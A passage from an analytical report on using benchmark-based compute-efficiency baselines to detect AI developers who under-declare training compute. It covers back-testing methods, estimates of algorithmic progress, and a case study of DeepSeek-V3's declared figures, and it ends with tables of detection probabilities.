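| Qwen2-72B | June | 3.0 × 10^24 | 16% | 43% | 190 |
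| DeepSeek-V2.5 | September | 1.8 × 10^24 | 14% | 46% | 490 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September | 7.8 × 10^24 | 20% | 58% | 710 |

All seven exceed a threshold of 3, six exceed 10, four exceed 30 and three exceed 100. The normal curve for MATH Level 5 predicts that about one in seven would exceed 10.

Most of the excess is common to the whole group. The geometric mean of the seven models' compute factors is about 65. Relative to that mean, only Qwen2.5-72B exceeds 10, with a factor of 11, and DeepSeek-V2.5 is next at about 8. The remaining spread has a standard deviation of 0.79 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.89 that the 186-fold gap implies. Comparing the models with their contemporaries would therefore have flagged one of the seven, whereas a baseline only a few months old flagged almost all of them.

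Meta's two 70-billion-parameter models are a useful check because Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. Llama 3 scored 22% in April and Llama 3.1 scored 39% in July, which corresponds to a 22-fold difference in efficiency on the fitted slope. Some of the gap may be due to the evaluations, which used different sampling settings and hosting companies.

Five models are far too few for a baseline. The slope has a standard error of 0.29. If it were one standard error steeper, the factor for Qwen2.5-72B would fall from about 710 to 70, four models would exceed a factor of 10, and none would exceed 100. Two of the five compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI derived the Mistral Large figure from a reported training cost of up to 20 million euros, assuming a price per chip-hour and 30% utilisation. The GPT-4 estimate has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

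GPQA Diamond gives a similar result. With six models released by April 2024 as the baseline, eight of nine models released from May to July exceed a threshold of 3, six exceed 10, four exceed 30 and two exceed 100. The comparison excludes four models that scored no better than guessing and one fine-tuned version of Llama 3. The two models above 100 are DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. DeepSeek built the second from a partly trained version of the first, so they are effectively a single case.

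### How to run a proper back-test

Most of the data needed for a larger back-test are already public. Mertens and colleagues have released their dataset and code, and Zhang and colleagues have released their new evaluations. Epoch AI provides free downloads of its database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems and of benchmark results from over 40 evaluations. The main difficulty is avoiding several errors that could lead to false conclusions.

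For each new model, the analyst should fit the baseline only to models that were already public, and must fix the benchmark, slope and anomaly threshold before looking at the new score. A 2024 model's current value on an index such as ECI depends partly on models released later, so the analyst would have to refit the index at each date from the scores available then. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it was moving ECI to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A back-test could use those estimates to separate models that clearly exceed the threshold from those that might have crossed it by chance.

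The back-test should use one entry per base model, preferably the developer's own post-trained release rather than the best-scoring derivative. If a base model is unusually good, dozens of its derivatives may exceed the threshold, though only one developer's declaration is in question. In the first leaderboard period, ten base models, each with at least ten entries, account for 436 entries in total, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, account for 299 (own calculation from Zhang and colleagues' published counts).

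The back-test should use compute figures that are independent of the scores. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so the analyst can filter out figures inferred from benchmark scores. It would also be sensible to run the back-test twice, once with all remaining models and once with only those graded "Confident", to see how many flags disappear.

**It is better to back-test every model at the same settings.** For ECI, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. That suits an index of what models can do at their best, but in a back-test it favours models that someone has tried in many settings or allowed to reason for a long time.

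The back-test needs a benchmark on which scores rise clearly with compute, because when the slope is near zero, even a small residual translates into an enormous compute factor. When Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to a smaller set of frontier models, GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition showed no pattern. They also reduced the six leaderboard benchmarks to a few components. The first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute, which suggests basing the back-test on that component or a similar composite.

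**Extrapolations should be reported separately.** Zhang and colleagues avoided extrapolation by leaving out models beyond the range of the earlier data, but a regulator can't do that. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so each year's largest models tend to exceed the range of the previous year's baseline. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* also tested compute-based predictions on held-out models and found that the error gradually increased with the distance of extrapolation. Performance was much less regular on individual tasks than when averaged over many.

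The missing evaluations need not be very expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure that selects the models that provide the most information about the boundary relative to their size, while keeping every range of compute represented. With about 20% of the full evaluation budget, it recovered nearly the same boundaries as the full evaluation, and 5% was enough on GPQA and MUSR.

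The results should name every flagged model, with its date, declared compute, score and compute factor, so that outsiders can see whether the flags fell on one developer or many and check for innocent explanations such as distillation. Predictions that don't use compute could help distinguish models tuned to benchmarks from models trained with hidden compute. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, which predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its results on others. On 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, its predictions were typically within 4.8 percentage points of the true score when it had five other results, and within 2.6 when it had ten. A model tuned to a few benchmarks, as Benchmaxx may have been, would score far above its predictions on them. Hidden compute would tend to raise all the scores together, so they would stay close to the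 predictions while the compute factor remained high.

Even a careful back-test could not confirm a very low false-positive rate. If none of 122 independent models exceeded a threshold, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would still be 2.4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 models with no flags (own arithmetic), and the dataset of Mertens and colleagues has token counts for only 211 base models. The public datasets also don't record which declarations were honest, so the analyst would have to treat every flag as a false alarm. This would overstate the false-positive rate if any of the flagged developers did leave out compute.

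## How soon does a baseline go out of date?

A baseline goes out of date because training data and methods keep improving. In the small back-test on MATH Level 5, new models with accurately declared compute quickly exceeded the threshold, though the test probably overstated the drift because its baseline had only five models. A sound baseline goes out of date as fast as the compute needed for a given capability falls, and published estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

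### How fast the compute requirement falls

The oldest widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which related how well 231 models predicted text to their scale and release date. The compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 (own arithmetic). The data end in 2023, and the study considered only the main training run.

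In December 2025 Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold, using benchmark scores instead of text prediction. They wrote a model's capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the slope, taken from Meta's Llama families, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly fall in compute is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6. The range runs from 1 to 50, largely because the slope is so uncertain.

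The highest figures, 16-fold and 60-fold, come from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher fitted lines to the least compute needed to reach each capability level. The median of these lines gives 16, and an average using his subjective weights gives about 60. His overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

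Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling price of running open models at a fixed level of performance, after dividing out cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same, but that comparison excludes much of what developers improve. Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates into 0.92 natural-log units a year, or about 2.5-fold, but he focuses mainly on the compute needed to run models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives two- to sixfold, citing research from 2024.

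Anson Ho, who worked on both Epoch AI studies, reviews most of this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). He calls the evidence shoddy, and his best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

A baseline runs through the average model, but most of these figures follow the best models, so none is quite what a regulator needs. The regression by Mertens and colleagues comes closer. In it, models from July 2024 to March 2025 did as well as earlier models trained with 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed for a given level of performance fell roughly 3.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). I would start from that rate, but I expect the true one to be higher now because the sample left out reasoning models.

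The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retested past innovations and attributes 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. That switch saves more compute in larger training runs. Over a decade, efficiency might have improved only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 22,000-fold in earlier estimates. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large models are extrapolated far beyond the data. If newer methods behave the same way, a baseline goes out of date faster for large models, and applying the same yearly correction at every scale would make models near the legal thresholds look suspicious even if their compute was declared honestly.

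### The dispute over sixtyfold

Scher measures how quickly others reach a known capability with less compute, which he calls catch-up. One critic objected that the first model to reach a level is sometimes inefficient, such as Llama 3.1-405B or Grok 3, which makes its successors look much more efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The critic conceded that the two models did not drive the result, but still thought the change was large given how little data had been removed.

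The method's instability is harder to answer. Yearly rates for individual capability levels ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In an extreme case from Ho's Epoch AI review, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, it also tends to put models whose compute was underestimated on the line. Scher accepts that the exact number is unreliable but argues that even the lower results mostly exceed threefold.

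They also disagree about which gains should count. Scher grants that later models have had more opportunity to train towards the benchmarks. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering. He regards that as progress like any other, while his critic points out that it moves some of the compute from training to use. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, but Scher keeps them because developers who are catching up do learn from existing models. For a regulator, Scher is right to count their gains in the drift, because the models that developers declare will include distilled ones.

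As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed falls about 40-fold a year (own arithmetic). One well-chosen pair from an efficient developer is weak evidence about the average rate. Scher and his critic ended up with fairly similar forecasts of how much less compute a particular high score would need after a year. Scher forecast a 20-fold reduction and his critic about 13-fold.

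### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose the compute requirement falls by a factor g each year and the regulator leaves the baseline alone. After t years, an average honest model has a compute factor of g^t. It reaches the anomaly threshold T when g^t = T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = log(T) ÷ log(g)

The table applies this to several thresholds (own arithmetic).

| Anomaly threshold | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
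|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| 30 | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 15 months | 10 months |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 30 keeps the baseline current for another year if progress is threefold a year, but for only about three more months if it is sixtyfold.

These lifetimes are also too long, because when the average model reaches the threshold, half of honestly declared models are already above it. The next table shows the false-positive rate at a threshold of 10 as the baseline ages, assuming the normal curve used earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic).

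| Age of the baseline | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 months | 8% | 10% | 19% |
| 6 months | 11% | 17% | 43% |
| 12 months | 20% | 36% | 89% |

The rate doubles in about six months at threefold progress, in less than four months at sixfold and in about seven weeks at sixtyfold. A regulator that can tolerate at most a doubling would have to refit the baseline that often.

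A baseline's age here means the time since its average model came out, which can be long before the analyst fitted the curve. If an analyst ignores release dates and uses models spread evenly over the past two years, the baseline is already a year old when the analyst fits it. At sixfold progress per year, the average new model would then have a compute factor of 6.

### Reasoning models as a break in the trend

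Reasoning models brought something closer to a jump than the steady progress a yearly rate assumes. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in the main run as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute effectively in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that a model could then match the earlier performance with about a tenth of the compute in its main run. That estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI warns in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that its method may even underestimate the gain.

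GPT-5 shows how such a jump makes an old baseline out of date. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run, because scaling up post-training on a smaller model was quicker and gave better returns. GPT-4.5 is a fair stand-in for the older methods. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow extrapolated the trend of Meta's eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

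Ho and colleagues score GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale. With their slope of 0.168, the older methods would have needed

e^((2.65 − 2.09) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 about 10^26, which is a fifth of a rough 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, then GPT-5's compute factor is 28 × 3.8, or about 107. The lowest and highest Llama slopes would make it 400 or 62 (all own arithmetic, as are the corrections that follow).

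GPT-5 would still have been flagged after adjusting for its release date. It came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5. Over that time, sixfold yearly progress accounts for a factor of 2.2, and sixtyfold yearly progress for about 6. That leaves a factor of 48 or 18, both above a threshold of 10. Also allowing for the tenfold gain from reasoning training reduces the 48 to about 5, which is within the ordinary spread between honestly declared models. But the regulator would have needed to know about that gain already, and there is no baseline of contemporary models for the first developers to use a new technique.

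Statistical methods can't reliably detect such a break in time. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the growth of capability, and their method usually detected it within two or three months when the data were moderately noisy. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On real data, it estimated a break in April 2024, when yearly growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a 1.95-fold increase that fell just short of the twofold change they required for a detection. The break also came several months before the first reasoning models, so they may not be the whole cause.

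The baseline kept moving after the jump. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes reasoning training growing tenfold every few months, a pace that could not last much beyond the point where reasoning training made up most of the total compute. This growth also makes it matter far more whether declared compute includes post-training. When post-training used a hundredth as much compute as the main run, leaving it out lowered the declared figure by about 1%. Once the two are equal, leaving it out halves the figure (own arithmetic).

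### What refitting hides

Frequent refitting keeps honest newcomers from being flagged for ordinary progress, but the baseline also absorbs any undeclared training in the models it is fitted to. Suppose some developers declare only a fifth of their compute and are otherwise average. If they account for 10% of the models, the refitted baseline rises by a factor of 5^0.1, or about 1.2, and their compute factor falls from 5 to 4.3. If they account for half, their factor falls to 2.2. If all existing developers do this, their factors fall to 1, and an honest newcomer looks five times less efficient than its rivals (own arithmetic).

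Gradual under-declaration is harder still to notice, because a refitted baseline shows only a product:

apparent progress = true progress × growth in under-declaration

If methods improve sixfold in a year while the typical ratio of true to declared compute grows by 50%, the baseline appears to improve ninefold. Nobody would have reason to question that figure, because it is well within the published estimates.

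Freezing the baseline and correcting it with an assumed rate of progress avoids this, but the baseline's accuracy then depends on that rate. If a regulator assumes sixfold progress a year and the actual rate is threefold, the baseline will be twice as demanding as it should be after one year, and violators will gain an extra factor of 2 before they are flagged. If the actual rate is sixtyfold, the average honestly declared model will appear to have used 10 times its declared compute (own arithmetic).

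It would be better to refit the baseline on models whose compute has been independently checked, or whose developers publish enough data and code for outsiders to check it. The regulator can then refit a second baseline on all declared models and track the gap between the two. If the declared models increasingly outperform verified ones with the same reported compute, either their developers have better secret methods or some of them are underreporting compute. The regulator can't tell which from the gap alone, but with a single baseline it wouldn't see the gap at all.

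Comparing each model with releases from the three months before and after it also helps, because ordinary progress then roughly cancels out. The comparison can't be finished until three months after the model's release.

### Missing figures at the frontier

All of this requires compute figures, and almost none are public for the strongest closed models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives capability scores from September 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162), but there appear to be no public estimates of their training compute. Compute figures for post-training are scarce even for older models, and Ho says this is why no existing estimate of progress properly captures post-training.

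Without such figures, an outsider has to extend the baseline from older or weaker models, which is nearly useless. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier. At the two Llama slopes of 15 and 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, 16 points correspond to 12 to 100 times the compute. Dividing by 13 months of progress, at anywhere between threefold and sixtyfold a year, gives a prediction for Astra of between a seventh of GPT-5's compute and 30 times as much (own arithmetic), a range so wide that almost any declaration would fit.

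The gap can also bias the baseline. If closed developers are more efficient than the open ones who publish their figures, a baseline built from open models is too low, and correctly declared frontier models look anomalous. If closed developers instead reach the frontier by using a lot of compute, the baseline is too high and violations are easier to miss.

A regulator that receives confidential declarations is better placed, but at the frontier there are few of them, and they are the figures it wants to test. With only three other models to compare against, one that declares a fifth of its compute raises the average by a factor of 1.7 (own arithmetic). There will also be fewer declarations at any given capability as time passes. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP one year takes about 1.7 × 10^24 the next, well under the European threshold. *The Closing Window*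 (2026) argues that compute thresholds have to come down as methods improve. If they don't, efficient newcomers will reach the same capability without having to declare anything, and the baseline will lose the models that would do most to keep it current.

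## What happened when DeepSeek's models looked too good for their declared compute?

The closest thing to a real flag came in January 2025, although nobody had set a threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so well on benchmarks that many people thought the training figures DeepSeek had published for it were too low to be true.

### The figures and the reaction

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. That totals 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated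 that this cost excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

DeepSeek published these figures voluntarily, and low figures were good publicity. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned readers to remember how much the compute story mattered to the company. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1-405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, and that V3 looked like the stronger model.

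Most of the public attention came after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 given further reinforcement learning. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, a drop that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called baffling in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Epoch AI reported widespread doubt about V3's figures. One reason it gave was that the model seemed too good compared with others trained on similar resources. Llama 3 70B, for example, had taken about twice the compute and did significantly worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods and found no evidence that DeepSeek was under-reporting.

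### Do the declared figures fit together?

Counting only the parameters that V3 uses on each token, the 6ND formula gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours provide a separate estimate. Epoch AI gives the H800's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. At that speed, the declared hours would deliver

2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

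V3's training therefore needed about 33% of peak speed (own arithmetic), which is within the usual 30 to 50% for large runs.

DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's peak speed, so the share of peak speed it achieved drops to about 17%. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800. It still found the figures plausible, and if anything thought the declared hours were high. Sparse models are hard to run efficiently because the chips must constantly pass tokens to one another. Epoch AI estimated that one part of this traffic alone could have taken more than 11 days if DeepSeek had done nothing to reduce it.

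*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which DeepSeek published later, gives a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the time DeepSeek declared for the main run. The paper's speed and utilisation figures also imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second per chip (own arithmetic). That fits the faster version of the H800, which The Next Platform had presumed DeepSeek was using in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*.

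*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar total without relying on DeepSeek's token count. It assumed 20 training tokens for each of the 671 billion parameters and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. The agreement is reassuring, but the 20-token assumption is a rule of thumb for how much text a developer should use, so it is weak evidence of DeepSeek's actual token count.

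A check like this can show that parts of a declaration contradict each other. If DeepSeek had declared only 200,000 chip-hours for the same model and text, its chips would have had to run at more than twice their FP8 peak (own arithmetic).

The check can't show that the figures are true, because nearly all of them come from DeepSeek. As Amodei notes, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens. If a developer had used twice the tokens and twice the hours it declared, the implied utilisation would still be 33%. Even if the hours are right, chips running at 50% of their BF16 peak could have processed about 22 trillion tokens in that time (own arithmetic). The check also doesn't cover separate training runs.

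One such run is known to have contributed to V3. It trained a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and DeepSeek transferred that model's reasoning ability to V3 during post-training. 5,000 chip-hours would hardly have covered that run. Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If the earlier run took the same amount, including it would raise V3's total by only about 19% (own arithmetic).

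That estimate may well be too high. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 from V3 at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 147,000 chip-hours, which could deliver at most 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at full BF16 speed (own arithmetic). Epoch AI had warned that it was guessing one of the main inputs and that the true figure could be half as large.

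### Total or active parameters

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters are in separate blocks called experts. Most of its layers have one expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which the network selects eight for each token. The rest stay idle, so they add almost nothing to the compute. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the ratio of V3's total to active parameters at 18 to 1.

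Mertens and colleagues list V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the 6ND formula gives the same figure, so they appear to have counted the idle parameters too. The table shows how this affects the compute factor. V3's corrected score on MMLU-Pro is 73.2% in both rows. The predictions use Mertens and colleagues' published full-sample coefficients, including the adjustments for release period and developer (own arithmetic).

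| Parameters counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted score | Residual (log-odds) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 671 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 55% | 0.80 | 10 |
| The 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10^24 | 31% | 1.79 | 180 |

With all its parameters counted, V3 is right at a threshold of 10, which about one in 18 honestly declared models would exceed under the normal curve used earlier. If only the active parameters are counted, a factor as high as V3's would occur in about one in 6,000 models under the same curve, and about one in 100 under the fat-tailed curve. The choice of slope matters less, since the slope for large models gives factors of about 7 with all parameters counted and 130 with only the active ones.

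The declared chip-hours rule out the higher count of 6.0 × 10^25 operations. To perform that many in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at six times their BF16 peak, or three times their FP8 peak (own arithmetic). The mistake would also have changed V3's legal position under the European rules, because the correct figure is about a third of the 10^25 threshold and the inflated one is six times it.

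The factor of 180 is probably too high, though, because it uses a corrected compute figure for V3 but an uncorrected baseline. DeepSeek had the lowest estimated efficiency of the ten major developers, and counting idle parameters may be part of the reason. Recalculating compute for all its sparse models without those parameters would raise the company's estimated efficiency and so lower the factor for V3.

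V3's advantage looks smaller in a comparison with one similar model, Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta released five months earlier and trained with about twice the compute. V3 scores about 8 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it 7 to 20 times as compute-efficient at the two Llama slopes. If efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year, adjusting for the five months between the models leaves a factor of roughly 3 to 13 (own arithmetic).

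### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei took DeepSeek's training figures at face value and argued that they were unremarkable. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year through better hardware, engineering and methods. He described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of 2 in cost. A new model at V3's level could therefore cost about an eighth as much as its American predecessors and still be on trend.

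Amodei's factor of 8 allows for a full year of progress. Over seven to ten months, the same rate gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling for V3's weaker performance. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million (own arithmetic). That range is compatible with "a few $10M's", the only figure he gave.

Amodei's argument is reasonable, but it compares dollars, and costs can fall because hardware gets cheaper as well as because training needs fewer operations. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stronger export controls on chips. His conclusion can be true even if V3 has a very high compute factor, because he compared V3 with some of the best American models, while the regression compares it mostly with small models and other people's fine-tuned versions. Epoch AI reached a similar view, estimating that DeepSeek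 was about six months behind the leading American developers in efficiency.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) treated the efficiency implied by these figures as real and argued that the export controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power better. A later article in Just Security argued that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", citing accusations of distillation from American companies. Both explanations could be partly right.

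### The claims about hidden chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis called the $6 million headline figure wrong because it covered only chip time for the pre-training run. The firm was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. That estimate doesn't contradict DeepSeek's declaration, which explicitly leaves out research and gives the cost of renting chips rather than owning them.

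A report that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, would matter more if it were true. Amodei repeated it but cautioned that nobody could be certain of it. Export controls had barred the H100 from China since its release, so DeepSeek could only have obtained H100s through smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with the controls. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed its V3 cluster's network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

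At V3's training speed, 50,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in 54 days, or 24 times V3's declared compute (own arithmetic, and an overestimate because the H20 is slower). With that many chips, DeepSeek could have hidden a much larger run. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so owning that many is not evidence of a false declaration.

### The claims about distillation

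DeepSeek has documented that some of its models learned from other models. Besides the transfer from its own R1 series, it acknowledged using Meta's Llama in some of its distilled models. Its researchers also wrote in *Nature* that V3's training data contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to TechSpot, they described this as incidental to collecting text from the web.

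The American companies allege something more deliberate. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' capabilities. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had also detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences.

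Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, gives more detail. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, including over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic said it was highly confident in the attribution, which it based on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies in the industry. It also said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, and it used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported.

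By April 2026 the allegation had become part of American policy. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in a White House memo that foreign distillation campaigns could yield products that seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. In written testimony to the House committee, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. Repeating the allegation in official settings added no evidence about how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1.

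If each of the 150,000 exchanges produced 8,000 tokens, they would total 1.2 billion tokens, or less than 0.01% of V3's training text (own arithmetic). Distillation on that scale is far too little to account for V3's broad knowledge. It could matter more for reasoning, because DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 samples for the fine-tuning stage of R1. But Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place, so they may have been for later models. These figures also exclude anything DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI.

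### What a flag would have added

An official using the method in December 2024 could have questioned DeepSeek within days of V3's release, a month before the public reaction. But the flag would not have shown whether DeepSeek had better methods, had learned from other companies' models or had used more chips than it declared.

Hidden compute can't plausibly explain the whole 180-fold gap. If V3 was only as efficient as the regression predicts, its training must have used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the highest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025. That would have taken the declared cluster about 27 years, and even 50,000 chips would have needed more than a year (own arithmetic). Most of the gap must therefore come from efficiency, distillation or a poor baseline. DeepSeek could still have left out half of its compute without anyone being able to tell from the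 score.

To rule that out, an inspector would have needed the cluster's logs, purchase and electricity records, and the training data to confirm the token count. Versions of the model saved during training would also have helped, because the inspector could have repeated a short stretch of the run and compared the results. Investigating distillation would have required the sources of DeepSeek's training data and the account records of OpenAI and Anthropic. Evidence for better methods was the easiest to get, since DeepSeek had published V3's weights and described its architecture in detail, and other developers could test its techniques in their own models.

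## How large an undeclared training run would the test catch?

With an anomaly threshold of 10, the test would reliably catch only developers that left nearly all of their compute undeclared. It would flag about 13% of developers that used twice the compute they declared, and half of those that used ten times what they declared.

### From hidden compute to a detection probability

Let k be true compute divided by declared compute. The compute factor is then efficiency times k, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

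log10(compute factor) = log10(efficiency) + log10(k)

For an honest developer k is 1, so the last term is zero. A developer that used ten times its declared compute moves up by one order of magnitude from wherever its efficiency would have put it. The test flags the model if the sum exceeds log10(T), where T is the anomaly threshold. If log10(efficiency) follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

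detection probability = 1 − Φ((log10 T − log10 k) ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean. The 41-fold efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues measured implies a σ of 0.63. For a developer that declares half its compute, the numerator is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Dividing by 0.63 gives 1.11, and 13% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The table repeats this for other values of k (own arithmetic).

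| True compute ÷ declared compute | Share of compute left out | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 13% |
| 3 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 30 | 97% | 78% |
| 100 | 99% | 94% |

The 6% in the first row is the false-positive rate. If a developer secretly uses twice the compute it declared, the chance of a flag rises only from 6% to 13%, so over 40% of the flags at that level would have occurred without the extra compute. For a 90% chance of detection, true compute must be about 64 times the declared figure. Using the fat-tailed curve from earlier changes none of these probabilities by more than three percentage points (own arithmetic).

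These results probably overstate how well the test works for the largest models, because the baseline is flatter there. If the largest models' scores vary as much in log-odds as those of other models, the shallower slope raises σ from 0.63 to about 1.06. The threshold would then have to rise from 10 to about 49 to keep the false-positive rate at 6%, and the test would flag only 26% of developers that used ten times their declared compute (own arithmetic).

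### What a better baseline would gain

Halving σ to 0.315 would reduce the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 41-fold to 6.4-fold. If the threshold stayed at 10, the main benefit would be fewer false positives. Small omissions would become harder to catch, because the test currently catches them only when the developer also happens to be efficient. The regulator would gain more by lowering the threshold to 3.2, which would bring the false-positive rate back to 6% (own arithmetic).

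| True compute ÷ declared compute | σ halved, threshold 10 | σ halved, threshold 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 2 | 1% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 74% |
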